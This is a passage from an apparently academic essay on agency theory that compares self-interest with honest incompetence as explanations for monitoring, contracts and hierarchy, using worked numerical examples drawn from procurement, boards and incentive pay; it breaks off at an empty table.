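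From the outside, guidance can look like monitoring. A manager going through a subordinate's work may be searching for signs of laziness or explaining what the company needs, and Karjalainen emphasises that Hendry means the second. She also mentions Wei Shen's observation that Hendry's proposal resembles the case for empowerment in stewardship theory. Empowerment differs from guidance, though, because it doesn't explain what the principal wants. A client who gives his adviser complete freedom shows that he trusts her without telling her what he means by "safe".

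Hendry's assumption that agents are honest also hides a risk of guidance. A client who explains himself at length to a dishonest adviser may reveal which charges he never reads.

### Boards that settle for good enough

*Beyond self-interest* (Hendry, 2005) applied the argument to company boards in a "satisficing world". Satisficing is Simon's word for settling for an option that is good enough.

Suppose a chief executive is looking for a company to buy, and that possible purchases would return anything from 0 to 20 per cent a year, with every figure equally likely. If she takes the first that promises at least 8 per cent, she will look at fewer than two companies on average and earn an average return of 14 per cent. If she holds out for 12 per cent, she will look at two or three and earn 16 per cent. Unless the extra search is expensive, shareholders do worse under the lower standard, but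 she may sincerely think she has done well for them.

A board that suspects her of laziness might offer her a larger bonus. If instead she doesn't know what shareholders expect, or how many better companies are for sale, the directors could tell her. But the directors have limits too, and if they also think 8 per cent is respectable, they will approve the purchase and nobody will notice the mistake.

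A board meant to restrain selfish executives needs independent directors, while one meant to help honest but fallible executives needs directors who know the business and hear about a decision before it is final. The same people may struggle to do both jobs, since an executive has reason to hide her doubts from directors who might dismiss her for having them. Van Ees, Gabrielsson and Huse (2009) also wanted research on boards to return to bounded rationality and satisficing, along with routines and bargaining between groups, which economists who wrote about boards had hardly considered.

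In Karjalainen's summary, Hendry argued that an honest agent's discretion sometimes works in the principal's favour, whereas an opportunist's always works against him. The first claim is right, because an adviser with some freedom may realise that her client's instructions don't fit his situation and depart from them to his benefit. The second is too strong, because a selfish agent with a share in the result, like Prendergast's manager in Armenia, will also use her discretion to increase it.

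Hendry thinks principals may face both opportunism and honest incompetence, and how much each contributes to their problems in a particular setting has to be determined from evidence.

### Cleaning contracts in the Finnish government

The most direct test of Hendry's ideas concerns how Finnish officials buy cleaning services. The government's central purchasing unit negotiates contracts with selected suppliers and expects every agency to use those contracts. Pooling orders should get agencies better terms, but many officials buy elsewhere. Estimates of their use of the central contracts ranged from 20 to 80 per cent of the potential, depending on what they were buying.

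Researchers call this "maverick buying", and it suits the comparison because either theory could explain it. An official may prefer a firm run by a friend, or he may never have heard of the contract. *Non-compliant work behaviour in purchasing* (Karjalainen, Kemppainen and van Raaij, 2009) draws on earlier research and interviews with purchasing professionals to describe forms of maverick buying that range from unintentional purchases to sabotage.

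Some officials go outside the contract because they think they are saving public money. Karjalainen and van Raaij, in *Factors Contributing to Different Forms of Maverick Buying*, give the example of one who spends half a working day looking for a mobile phone that costs 10 per cent less than the one in the contract. If the phone in the contract costs €300 and four hours of his time cost €100, he has spent €100 of working time to save €30. Self-interest does not explain this very well.

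In a case study of the drug company GlaxoSmithKline by Susan Kulp and colleagues, lack of information accounted for about a third of the off-contract buying of laboratory supplies and about half of the off-contract hotel bookings. Other motives could explain the rest.

Kauppi and van Raaij (2015) tested the two explanations together in *Opportunism and Honest Incompetence*. They studied purchases of cleaning services because many officials order them, local suppliers are easy to find, and the central contract had existed for several years. About 1,200 eligible buyers received the survey, and 230 replied. The researchers discarded 16 replies with too many neutral answers, leaving 214. Katri Kauppi earlier published under the name Karjalainen, and her 2009 thesis contains a first version of the analysis, written with Erik van Raaij.

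Many agencies had no reliable spending records, so officials reported their own compliance, in anonymous replies. They also answered questions about each remedy. For guidance, they said whether the central unit kept them informed, answered their questions and asked for their advice. For training, they said whether they had received enough on subjects such as procurement law and the cleaning contract. For output monitoring, they said whether anyone tracked their use of the contracts.

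The 2015 article reports that guidance and training helped reduce off-contract buying but that output monitoring did not. The thesis had reported that output monitoring helped.

| Remedy | 2009 thesis | 2015 article |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance | Smaller information gaps and less goal conflict | Less off-contract buying |
| Training | Smaller information gaps, no clear effect on goal conflict | Less off-contract buying |
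| Output monitoring | Higher compliance | No reduction in off-contract buying |
| Incentives | Higher compliance | Not one of the three remedies studied |

The effects of monitoring and incentives in the thesis were modest. Compliance was 0.18 of a standard deviation higher among officials who scored one standard deviation higher on output monitoring, other things equal. The figure for incentives was 0.16. Monitoring how officials went about their purchases, as opposed to whether they used the contract, had no clear effect. Guidance and training were more strongly related to information gaps, with figures of −0.39 and −0.25 respectively.

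Guidance may explain why the effect of output monitoring disappeared, but the correlations printed in the thesis count against this. The thesis left guidance and training out of its main equation for compliance. If agencies that monitor their buyers also tend to guide them, its estimate for monitoring may have included some of the effect of guidance. However, a regression of compliance on only these three remedies, calculated from those correlations, gives output monitoring the largest weight. The weights are about 0.27 for output monitoring, 0.16 for guidance and 0.12 for training.

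The change therefore probably came from how Kauppi and van Raaij measured the variables or which other factors they controlled for. The 2015 article separates two kinds of information gap that the thesis added together: what the buyer knows and the central unit does not, and what the central unit knows and the buyer does not. A result that depends on such choices is a weak basis for telling governments to stop monitoring.

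The finding on training looks more secure because Karjalainen and van Raaij's analysis of the three types of maverick buying also found that training helped against such buying, while rewards and sanctions did not. Limiting officials' freedom in placing orders helped against all three types. This would work under either theory, since an ordering system that displays only approved suppliers informs officials who don't know which ones to use and hinders those who would deliberately buy elsewhere.

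### What the Finnish survey measured

The statements in the 2009 questionnaire do not separate the two theories as clearly as its headings do. One statement about output monitoring was that the agency had set specific goals for using the contracts. An official who agrees with it has learned what his principal wants, so some of what the thesis counts as monitoring is also guidance. The apparent benefit of monitoring in 2009 is therefore not good evidence that officials were selfish.

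The measure of goal conflict has a similar problem. Officials rated how well the central contract met their local needs, and an official who wants clean offices for his colleagues might give it a low score without hoping to gain anything himself. "Incentives" mainly meant the fear of being caught and reprimanded, because the government's wage system did not allow pay for performance. So we can't tell from the survey whether a bonus would have worked.

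Causation could also run the other way for guidance, because officials who already use the central contracts have more reason to talk to the central unit and may think better of it. Fewer than a fifth of eligible buyers gave usable replies, so those who cared about the rules may be overrepresented.

Evidence from the United States broadly fits Hendry's account. *An exploration of knowledge-based factors affecting procurement compliance* used a survey of 219 government procurement professionals, who must follow extensive rules when they buy services. Their compliance depended on experience, staff turnover and how well the agency had defined the service it wanted. Honest incompetence therefore seems to matter both in the agent, who may lack experience, and in the principal, who may define the service poorly. The tables in the Finnish thesis likewise show slightly smaller information gaps among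 officials with longer service, although its discussion of the results states the reverse.

### If both theories predict the same thing

An obvious objection to Hendry is that two theories that make the same predictions can't be tested against each other. For example, Rothkopf and Pibernik (2016) modelled maverick buying, in which local units bypass the official supplier, as an ordinary problem of hidden action. They used the model to analyse how companies try to prevent such buying, and did not need to assume that anyone was confused.

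This objection applies equally to the standard theory, and to that extent Hendry is right. But the overlap shows only that selfishness isn't needed to explain agency costs and monitoring. Selfishness may still explain them in many cases.

The theories make different predictions about what happens when a principal changes one thing at a time.

| What the principal does | Selfish, competent agent | Honest, fallible agent |
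|---|---|---|
| Explains what he wants and why | Carries on as before | Usually does better |
| Makes detection more likely | Behaves better | Changes little |
| Examines past mistakes | Nearly all of them favour the agent | Many of them also cost the agent something |

Real interventions tend to combine information with monitoring. A letter warning officials about audits also informs them that the contract exists, and a friendly briefing reminds them that someone cares whether they use it. Researchers could test the Finnish case more sharply by sending a randomly chosen half of officials a page explaining the contract and its benefits, then measuring purchases from invoices instead of self-reports. All the officials would already know that the contract existed and that auditors might check. If the explanation alone reduced off-contract buying, selfishness would be a poor account of why officials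 had bought off-contract before. Other researchers have avoided some of these difficulties by comparing what agents choose for their clients with what they choose for themselves.

Hendry's theory is testable, but anyone who uses it loosely can explain away any result. If training works, the agents were incompetent. If training fails, perhaps they needed guidance, and if guidance fails too, perhaps the principal explained himself badly. To prevent this, researchers have to say in advance which remedy should work and how soon.

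### Honest mistakes as an excuse

An adviser who always recommends the fund with the highest commission can say that she honestly thought it was the best. *Evaluating Excuses*, a study of how the public judges noncompliance, raises the same concern about officials who carry out other people's policies. They may fail for reasons ranging from intransigence to incompetence. If they can present their failure sympathetically, they may be able to obstruct a policy without much public anger.

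A principal can check a claim of honest incompetence against the pattern of mistakes. If an adviser's errors are equally likely to help or hurt her, the chance that ten in a row help her is 1 in 1,024. Even odds would be an unfair standard for the honest adviser who took the higher commission whenever she couldn't tell which fund was better, and so recommended the better-paying fund to 65 per cent of her clients. But the chance that she recommended it to all of ten randomly chosen clients is still only about 1 in 75.

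Honesty doesn't remove all responsibility. An adviser who knows she doesn't understand pensions should say so before advising on them. And once her client has explained what he means by "safe", she can no longer use the vagueness of his instructions as an excuse.

The opposite mistake, treating honest failure as cheating, can also do harm. Kauppi, Brandon-Jones and colleagues (2024), in *If only we'd known*, consider suppliers who mean well but fail because the buyer never communicated his "hidden expectations". They argue that cognitive biases can lead the buyer to misjudge the cause, and that the resulting conflict may end a relationship that both sides would have done better to keep. Their article is theoretical, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

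The retired client could easily make this mistake. Suppose one adviser in five is selfish, and that half of the selfish advisers and a quarter of the honest ones leave their clients with an unsuitable portfolio. Out of 100 clients, 10 will have an unsuitable portfolio from a selfish adviser and 20 from an honest one. A client who knows only that his portfolio is unsuitable should therefore think it twice as likely that his adviser was honest. If he dismisses her and gives the same vague instructions to someone else, he will keep losing the £400 a year that those instructions cost him.

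## Would contracts and hierarchy be needed if everyone were honest?

If honest advisers leave more clients with unsuitable portfolios than selfish ones do, a world of honest people might need almost as many contracts and managers as ours does. Williamson believed the opposite. "But for opportunism," he wrote in 1993, "most forms of complex contracting and hierarchy vanish." Hierarchy here means doing work inside an organisation, where a manager can give orders, instead of buying it from an independent supplier.

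Williamson accepted that honest people would still write incomplete contracts, which do not say what each party must do in every circumstance, because nobody can foresee everything. But they could deal with the gaps as they appeared. Each would promise at the start to share all relevant information and to cooperate, both during the contract and at each renewal. Williamson called this promise a "general clause". It is easy to make, but it does not protect a party if the other will break it when they would gain by doing so.

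The shop owner, for example, might want a baker to make a loaf for her alone, which would require him to buy a £60,000 machine that he could resell for only £10,000. Once he had bought it, she could threaten to leave unless he gave up as much as £50,000 of the agreed price. If one buyer in ten would do this, the baker loses £5,000 on average and, if he doesn't mind risk, will charge that much more. She could instead leave a deposit that he keeps if she breaks her word, which is the better choice if arranging it costs her less than £5,000. Two people who knew each other to be honest could do without the deposit and the higher price.

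Nine in ten buyers in this example are honest, but they all pay the higher price because the baker can't tell them from the dishonest one. Williamson's argument holds even if only a minority is dishonest. The price depends on what the baker believes about buyers. If every buyer were honest but he thought one in ten was not, he would still charge the extra £5,000. Honesty would therefore remove the need for safeguards only if people could count on it.

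### Misunderstandings that nobody notices

Hodgson (2004), in *Opportunism is not the only reason why firms exist*, objects that Williamson treats opportunism as the only reason for contracts and hierarchy, though Hodgson does not deny that it exists or matters. He follows an instruction through four stages: the principal puts what she wants into words, the agent interprets the words, the agent decides what to do about them, and his actions have some result. Opportunism can enter only at the third stage. Even there, an agent may depart from his instructions because he finds them immoral or thinks they will hurt the company.

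If each stage goes right 95 per cent of the time, the principal gets what she wanted about 81 per cent of the time. Removing every failure at the third stage would raise this only to about 86 per cent. These figures are invented. Hodgson does not measure how often each kind of failure happens, and he doesn't need to, because Williamson made a general claim about what would happen without opportunism.

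Hodgson gives the example of a relative, a British personal assistant at an American company. Her boss handed back a one-page document and told her to "post it". He meant that she should pin it to the notice board, but she mailed it to the person named at the top.

A general clause would not have helped them, because it commits both sides to put things right once they see a problem, and nobody saw this one until the letter had gone. The clause works much better for a gap that both sides can see. If the price of flour doubles, an honest baker can show the shop owner his bills, and they can agree to split the extra cost.

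Hodgson thinks the mistake has practical consequences. A manager who believes that hierarchy exists to restrain opportunists will act as a "gendarme" and neglect the role of "educator", which is to make sure people understand the organisation's goals. This is close to Hendry's case for guidance. Hodgson adds that monitoring may achieve nothing when the manager doesn't understand the work. The shop owner could watch a programmer build her website all day without knowing whether he was doing it well.

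But independent businesses that deal with each other for years can also learn to understand each other, as Hodgson acknowledges. His argument therefore shows that honest people would need some way to prevent misunderstandings, though not necessarily a firm. He also concedes that people who had exactly the same aims, and knew it, would need only minimal governance, but the models below show that even these people can need more.

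### Honest quarrels inside a company

Foss and Weber (2016), in *Moving Opportunism to the Back Seat*, ask what honest colleagues would quarrel about and whether the company's structure affects how often they do. They rely on two ideas from psychology. The first is that people make sense of a situation through a frame, a simplified picture of it, and that people in different departments acquire different frames. The second is that people compare themselves with others in biased ways, for instance by taking more credit for a success than an outsider would give them.

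Foss and Weber describe three kinds of conflict that can follow. People may interpret the same term differently. In a drug company, for example, "PC" can mean "placebo control" to the researchers and "personal computer" to the technical staff. People may also disagree about whose job something is, as when the print and digital arms of the *New York Times* both believed they controlled the pricing of its iPad edition. Finally, they may disagree about who deserves credit. After a successful launch, the researchers may praise their technology while the marketing staff praise their campaign.

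They then predict how common each conflict will be in three types of company. A unitary company has a department for each function, such as finance or marketing. A multidivisional company has a division for each group of products. A project matrix groups specialists into temporary teams.

| Conflict over | Unitary | Multidivisional | Project matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| What something means | High | Medium | Low |
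| Whose job it is | Low | Medium | High |
| Who deserves the credit | High | Low | High |

Accountants and engineers in a unitary company train separately and often spend their whole careers in one department. They easily misunderstand each other, but they rarely mistake each other's work for their own. People who move between project teams get plenty of practice at explaining themselves to other specialists, but their roles are less distinct and they compete with one another for good assignments.

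If these predictions are right, a company staffed entirely by honest people would still have to choose its structure carefully, and no structure would suit every purpose. Foss and Weber illustrate the predictions with examples but do not test them.

The conflict over credit also depends on self-interest, although nobody has to lie. Suppose the researchers sincerely think they earned 65 per cent of a £100,000 bonus, and the marketing staff sincerely think they earned 55 per cent. Together they will ask for £120,000. If neither group wanted the money, their disagreement would cost nothing. Foss and Weber accept this, since they write about people who may be self-interested but are not opportunistic. They quote Armen Alchian and Susan Woodward's remark that "different but honest perceptions can lead to disputes that are costly to resolve".

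They also reconsider investments that are valuable only in one relationship, like the baker's machine. They expect two departments to become more aware of their differences and quarrel more when only one makes such an investment, but to have less conflict when both do. Williamson also favours commitments from both sides, but as protection against exploitation. A researcher who found that such commitments reduced conflict therefore couldn't tell which explanation was right.

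### Promises that people mean and then break

Someone may also understand an agreement perfectly, intend to keep it and still fail to do so. Verbeke and Greidanus (2009), in *The end of the opportunism vs trust debate*, studied broken commitments in nine multinational companies. They proposed replacing opportunism with a wider idea, "bounded reliability", which covers both intentional deceit and "benevolent preference reversal", where someone makes a promise in good faith but later puts something else first.

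For example, the head of a company's Spanish branch might promise in March to lend two engineers to a project in Germany, then keep them at home in June because a Spanish customer's factory has broken down. He meant the promise when he made it, and he is still trying to serve the company when he breaks it.

This is a more serious problem for Williamson than a misunderstanding, because a general clause is a promise that people might sincerely make and then fail to keep. Reminders, deadlines or penalties could be useful even between people who never lie. Williamson could reply that a fully honest person would ask the Germans to release him from his promise before breaking it. Asking would reduce the harm, but the German project would still lack its engineers.

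Verbeke and Greidanus admit that their cases could not show whether companies without procedures for improving reliability break more commitments. Their concept of bounded reliability also covers almost any broken promise, so it predicts little until someone specifies which promises people will break and when.

Lumineau and Verbeke (2016), in *Let's Give Opportunism the Proper Back Seat*, use bounded reliability to criticise Foss and Weber. They welcome Foss and Weber's attempt to give opportunism a smaller role, but think the pair attribute too much to bounded rationality. A manager may neglect the company's goals even when he has all the information he needs and interprets it correctly. Lumineau and Verbeke would explain his conduct as a failure of commitment.

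Lumineau and Verbeke also point out that scholars of international business had long made little use of opportunism in explaining why firms exist. For example, a company that wants to license a secret process has to describe it to possible buyers first. Even an honest buyer who declines can't forget the description, and it may influence his later plans. The company may therefore prefer to open its own factory abroad.

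Their most useful objection is about how to test the table above. Managers who expect a particular conflict are likely to choose the structure that handles it best. Suppose a company adopts project teams because its specialists constantly misunderstand each other, and the teams halve the number of misunderstandings. The company might still have more of them than a unitary company that never had many. In a survey of the two companies, project teams would appear to cause misunderstandings.

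In their reply, Foss and Weber said that they had tried only to add a second source of costs to the theory, never to remove opportunism from it. They also argued that even the narrower version their critics favoured produces no governance problem without opportunism.

### People who want exactly the same thing

Economists have also studied organisations whose members' interests do not conflict. Radner (2018), in *The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics*, defines a team as a group of decision makers who have the same interests and beliefs but control different decisions and may have different information. Team theorists ask who should decide what, who should know what, and what rule each member should follow.

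Imagine two sisters who run bakeries in neighbouring villages, pool their money and share one oven. Every morning, each sister has an even chance of receiving an order worth £100. The oven can hold only one order. If both sisters try to use it, they lose both orders and waste £80 of ingredients.

| Arrangement | Average earnings per morning |
|---|---|
| Each bakes whenever she has an order | £30 |
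| Only the elder sister uses the oven | £50 |
| They telephone each other first | £75, less the cost of the call |

The sisters should telephone if a call costs less than £25, and otherwise reserve the oven for one of them. They trust each other completely and want the same thing, but with the first arrangement they earn less than half of what they would earn with a cheap call. Even if they promised to cooperate, the younger sister still wouldn't know whether the elder one had an order that morning.

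Arrow and Radner (1979), in *Allocation of Resources in Large Teams*, studied a larger organisation, in which a resource manager divides supplies among many processes, each with its own manager. In one of the two arrangements they compared, the resource manager has full information, while each process manager knows only about his own process. This looks much like a head office and its departments, even though nobody in the model needs monitoring.

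Williamson knew this work and agreed that team theory rests on bounded rationality alone. He could add that the sisters might own separate businesses and reach the same arrangement by contract. The example is a better argument against Hodgson's concession, because the sisters' choice of rule still matters even though they share the same aims. Foss and Weber similarly concede that full commitment to the same objective would leave only trivial problems of contracting and hierarchy.

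### Two honest reviewers who make mistakes

The sisters lack information but never misjudge what they have. In *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (1985), Sah and Stiglitz study people who do make errors of judgment, and they deliberately leave incentives out of the model. They returned to the subject in *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986).

Suppose a company is considering 100 sites for new shops. Half would gain it £100,000 each, and the other half would lose money. A reviewer approves 80 per cent of the good sites and, by mistake, 30 per cent of the bad ones. With two reviewers, the company could require approval from both, which Sah and Stiglitz call a hierarchy, or from either one, which they call a polyarchy.

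If both reviewers must approve, a good site passes with probability 0.8² = 64 per cent and a bad one with probability 0.3² = 9 per cent. If one approval is enough, the company rejects a site only when both reviewers do, so a good site passes with probability 1 − 0.2² = 96 per cent and a bad one with probability 1 − 0.7² = 51 per cent.

| Rule | Good shops opened | Bad shops opened | Total gain if a bad shop loses £100,000 | Total gain if a bad shop loses £50,000 |
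|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 40 | 15 | £2.5m | £3.25m |
| Both must approve | 32 | 4.5 | £2.75m | £2.975m |
| Either can approve | 48 | 25.5 | £2.25m | £3.525m |

The company should require approval from both reviewers when a bad shop loses £100,000, but from only one when it loses £50,000. The two rules give different results only when the reviewers disagree, which happens on average with 16 of the good sites and 21 of the bad ones. Opening all 37 would gain £1.6 million from the good shops but lose £2.1 million on the bad ones at £100,000 each, so in that case the company should reject them all. The two rules do equally well when a bad shop loses about £76,000.

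Reviews also cost money. If both reviewers must approve a site, the second needs to look only at the 55 sites that the first approved. When a bad shop loses £100,000, those 55 extra reviews increase the company's gain by £250,000 compared with using a single reviewer, so they are worthwhile if each costs less than about £4,500.

A larger organisation can reduce both kinds of error at once. Suppose the company has two pairs of reviewers and opens a shop if both members of either pair approve. It will then open 87 per cent of the good shops and 17 per cent of the bad ones, which is better on both counts than a single reviewer. Sah and Stiglitz show that enough layers of this kind would eliminate mistakes altogether, as long as each reviewer does better than chance, so the only obstacle is the expense.

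Their later article *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988) works out how many members of a committee should have to agree. If three of the company's reviewers decided by majority vote, for example, they would open 90 per cent of the good shops and 22 per cent of the bad ones.

All these figures assume that the reviewers make their mistakes independently. If both rely on the same wrong forecast of the local population, the second approval adds nothing. Colleagues who trained together and read the same reports may often make the same mistakes, so the figures probably overstate how much extra reviewers help.

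Williamson thought that economists who believed socialism could work had overlooked opportunism among officials. Sah and Stiglitz, who wanted to compare whole economies as well as companies, found a difference between economic systems that would remain even if every official were honest. An economy rejects more good projects when several people must approve each one, and pursues more bad projects when any one of many firms can go ahead.

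The rule for choosing managers matters too. Suppose a competent manager picks a competent successor 80 per cent of the time, and an incompetent manager does so 40 per cent of the time. In the long run, two thirds of managers are competent. If two managers each choose their own successor, both posts have competent people 44 per cent of the time and incompetent people 11 per cent of the time. If the senior manager fills both posts, the figures rise to 48 and 15 per cent. The average manager is equally good in both systems, but there are more very good and very bad periods when the senior manager fills both posts.

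Sah and Stiglitz argue that a hierarchy can do worse than a polyarchy, even though the people at the top could decide to leave their subordinates alone. They reason that someone with the right to intervene also has an obligation to do so when things go wrong, and must collect the information to judge when that is. Even an honest head office may therefore find it hard to leave a division alone. Williamson also doubted that a central authority could limit itself to helpful interventions, but he blamed opportunism.

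### When both sides are sure they are right

The reviewers in this model accept the company's rule when they disagree. In Van den Steen's *Interpersonal Authority in a Theory of the Firm* (2010), an employee who thinks an instruction is mistaken may ignore it. The employee and the manager disagree openly about what to do, which Harris and Raviv's model rules out.

Suppose the shop owner wants to sell cheaper goods, and her manager wants to sell more expensive ones. Each sincerely believes that their own plan would raise the year's takings by £40,000 more than the other's. If he ignores her instructions, she will find out at the end of the year, after paying his bonus, and dismiss him. That would cost him £4,000, because his next job would pay less.

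With a bonus share of 5 per cent, he expects to gain only £2,000 by following his own plan, so he obeys her. With a share of one third, he expects to gain £13,333 and disobeys. He starts to disobey when the share reaches 10 per cent. A larger share makes him care more about the result, and he thinks her plan will produce a worse one.

In the linear model, one third was the best share for a selfish manager who dislikes risk. The owner now has a reason to offer less, because a larger bonus makes the manager work harder at a plan she thinks is wrong. To keep his share at one third and still have him obey, she would have to make the job worth at least £13,333 more to him than his next one, which means raising his salary by at least £9,333.

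She can't solve the problem by hiring someone kinder, because a manager who cared about her would be the hardest of the managers in this example to command. If he had no bonus but valued her money half as much as his own, he would believe that disobeying would make her £40,000 richer. That would be worth £20,000 to him, five times what he would lose by being out of a job.

Van den Steen uses this to explain some typical features of firms. A firm usually owns the equipment and premises its employees use, and it ties their pay only weakly to results. Both arrangements give a manager authority over employees who disagree with her. If the shop manager owned the building, he could continue with his own plan after she dismissed him, so the threat of dismissal would be less effective. Franchisees and Prendergast's manager in Armenia have strong incentives, which fits this account because their principals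 want them to use their own judgement.

An owner can also try to change her manager's mind. *Authority versus Persuasion* (Van den Steen, 2008) analyses this choice and quotes Simon's observation that when discussion fails to settle a disagreement, one side's authority must. A £3,000 customer survey that convinced the manager would cost the owner much less than the higher salary. Both are confident, so each will expect the survey to convince the other. One of them will be disappointed, but if it is the owner, the survey may have saved her from an expensive mistake.

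Models of this kind need careful handling, because a modeller who can assign people any beliefs can explain almost any behaviour. But lasting disagreement between sensible people is fairly common, and ruling it out is at least as strong an assumption as allowing for it.

### What honesty would and would not remove

If everyone could count on everyone else to be honest, there would be no need for structures whose only purpose is to prevent exploitation. The baker would not need to ask for a deposit, and the shop owner would not need a camera over the cashier's till. Even if her manager cared only about himself, she could ask him how hard he had worked and pay him accordingly, as in Hafalir and Menzies's model.

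Other structures would remain but become less common. The shop owner would still count the tills, though perhaps less often. The company with 100 sites would still require two approvals for its riskier shops. Suppose landlords had been bribing its reviewers, so that each approved 50 per cent of the bad sites instead of 30 per cent. The company should then require both approvals whenever a bad shop would lose more than £64,000. Once the bribes stopped, this threshold would rise to £76,000, and the company would drop the second review only for shops with potential losses between the two figures.

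Honest people would still need to decide who has the final say. If the shop manager has promised only to cooperate, he does not know whether to follow the owner's plan when he thinks it will harm her. A promise to obey would settle this, and if he always kept it, she could set his bonus at any level and never need to threaten him with dismissal. But they would still have a hierarchy, even though nobody had to enforce it, because she would give the orders and he would follow them.

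Williamson could still argue that honest people would not need firms. The shop company could pay two independent consultants to review its sites, and the baker and the shop owner could name an arbitrator in their contract. Most of the models above explain why organisations need rules about who knows and decides what, but not why everyone should have the same employer. Van den Steen's model gives a reason, but it depends on employees who would ignore instructions if they had less to lose. Williamson would call this opportunism if they had promised to follow the instructions and secretly ignored them.

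## When the principal asks for the wrong thing

A shop manager who keeps his promise to obey the owner will carry out even her bad instructions. If she asks him only to increase the week's takings, he may talk customers into buying things they don't want, and some of those customers won't come back. The owner may conclude that he is chasing his bonus, even though he has done what she asked.

### Rewarding one thing and hoping for another

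The management scholar Steven Kerr collected cases of this kind in *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B* (1975). Universities hope that professors will teach well, but promote them for their research. American soldiers in the Second World War could go home once their side had won, while those in Vietnam went home when their tour of duty ended, regardless of who was winning. Kerr thought this difference helped explain why soldiers in Vietnam avoided combat more often.

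One of his cases was an insurance company that withheld merit rises from anyone who was absent or late three times within six months. It counted each absence once, however long it lasted, so a worker close to the limit could extend his second absence until the first was more than six months old.

Some of the cases are weaker than they look. Kerr argued that doctors diagnose illness too readily, because they get into more trouble for missing a disease than for treating a healthy person. He cited a study of chest X-rays with about 50 false alarms for every missed case of tuberculosis. But when a disease is rare, false alarms can far outnumber missed cases even if doctors have no bias towards either error. Suppose 100 people in 10,000 have a disease and doctors misread 5 per cent of all X-rays, whether or not the patient is ill. They will miss 5 cases and raise 495 false alarms, a ratio of 99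 to 1.

Kerr thought that people generally find out what earns a reward and then do it, or pretend to. His article shifts the blame from the agent to whoever designed the rewards, but it keeps the standard theory's assumption that agents are self-interested. He also allowed for hypocrisy, since a university that praises teaching but promotes researchers may be getting exactly what it wants.

Many of Kerr's readers concluded that organisations should pay for A if they want A. *On the folly of hoping for A* (2008) criticises research on accounting and control for increasingly reducing his "reward system" to incentive pay and neglecting the other ways companies influence behaviour.

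### When a flat wage is best

It is difficult to pay for work that nobody can measure. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) gives the example of paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expect teachers to work harder, while opponents expect them to drill pupils for the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing. In a model with only one task, the supporters must be right, because the teacher has nothing else to neglect.

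Suppose a homeowner hires a builder for a new kitchen. The builder is content to work forty hours a week but no longer, and he doesn't mind how he divides that time between working carefully and finishing quickly. The homeowner can measure his speed but not his care. The value to her of a week's work is £5 times the hours he spends on care times the hours he spends on speed, so a kitchen built with no care is worth nothing.

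If she pays a flat fee and asks him to divide his time equally, the week is worth 5 × 20 × 20 = £2,000. If she adds a bonus of £1 for each hour's worth of speed, he has a reason to put all forty hours into speed, and the week is worth nothing. She should pay no bonus, even if he doesn't mind risk. In the linear model with one task, by contrast, a manager who doesn't mind risk should receive all the takings.

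This builder is an extreme case, because he gives up £2,000 of her money for £40 of his own. If he valued every £100 of benefit to her at £1 to himself, even that slight goodwill would prevent most of the damage. With the same bonus, he would spend thirty hours on speed and ten on care, and the week would be worth £1,500.

When the tasks compete less completely for the agent's time, the best bonus shrinks but doesn't vanish. If we leave out risk, Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula amounts to this:

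best bonus = value of the measured work − value of the other work it displaces

If an extra unit of measured work is worth £10 and displaces half a unit of other work worth £12 a unit, the bonus should be £10 − £6 = £4. If it displaces a whole unit, the formula gives −£2, so the principal would want to discourage the measured work. The two kinds of work can also help each other, and if each unit of measured work brings half a unit of the other, the bonus should be £16.

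This may explain why so many employees have weak incentives or none. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that commercial building contracts often include a bonus or penalty for timing, while contracts for work on homes seldom do. They think this is because commercial buyers can specify and check quality better. Another explanation they mention is that homeowners keep changing the design, and each change would cancel the deadline.

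They apply the same idea to fast food. Franchisees keep at least 90 per cent of their sales, while managers of similar company-owned restaurants typically have no explicit incentives. A salaried manager with a large bonus on this year's sales might neglect the building and the restaurant's reputation, which belong to the company. A franchisee has a reason to protect the value of her own business, so the company can safely let her keep most of the sales. Prendergast's explanation, that franchisees have more decisions to make, also fits these facts.

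Principals have remedies besides weaker bonuses. Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend separating jobs so that one person does the easily measured work, with strong incentives, and another does the rest. An employer can also forbid competing activities. It can let a salesman on commission run errands during the workday, because he loses commission when he misses sales, but a clerk on a fixed wage may need a rule against it.

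### Three managers and one bad measure

The economist George Baker proposed a way to calculate the loss from using a bad measure. Suppose the shop manager can put effort e₁ into selling today and effort e₂ into looking after customers so that they return. The owner gains e₁ + e₂. The burden of effort on the manager is e₁²/2 for the first task and e₂²/2 for the second, and nothing depends on luck.

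Their joint surplus is largest when he sets both efforts at 1. The owner then gains 2, his effort costs 1, and the surplus is 1. But the till records only e₁. If she pays him a bonus of b for each unit of e₁, he chooses e₁ = b and e₂ = 0, which gives a surplus of b − b²/2. The best bonus is b = 1, which gives a surplus of 1/2.

In Baker's geometric approach, the owner's aim is an arrow pointing to (1, 1), because it gives equal weight to both tasks. The measure is an arrow pointing to (1, 0), so the angle between them is 45 degrees. Budde (2006) shows in *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks* that the square of the cosine of this angle is the share of the possible surplus that the best bonus can achieve. The squared cosine of 45 degrees is 1/2, so the best bonus achieves half of that surplus.

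| What the measure records | Best bonus | Surplus |
|---|---|---|
| Both tasks equally | 1 | 1 |
| Selling, and customer care at half weight | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Selling only | 1 | 0.5 |
| Selling, and effort spent on massaging the figures | 0.5 | 0.25 |

In the last row, manipulating the figures takes as much effort as selling and doesn't benefit the owner. The second row is more encouraging, because a measure that gives customer care half its proper weight loses only a tenth of the surplus.

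The rule about angles holds only when the tasks are equally hard and independent. Budde generalises it to tasks that interact. If selling and looking after customers each made the other easier, a bonus on selling would also encourage some customer care. With the strength of interaction in Budde's example, a bonus based on the till would produce 3/4 of the possible surplus.

Sometimes the owner can afford to measure either task but not both. She could then offer a bonus of 2 per unit and toss a coin at the end of the year to decide which task to measure. Each unit of either task would earn the manager 1 on average, so he would choose (1, 1). He would also bear no risk, since equal effort earns him the same bonus whichever task is measured.

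These calculations assume a selfish manager. Now suppose that the till records only selling and that the shop could have any one of three managers. The first is selfish and earns the bonus of 1. The second is completely loyal, meaning that he values the owner's money as much as his own, but he thinks she cares only about today's takings. The third is equally loyal and knows her real aim. A bonus makes no difference to either loyal manager, because it only moves money between two people whose wealth he values equally.

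| Manager | Effort now | Surplus now | Effort after she explains her aim | Surplus then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
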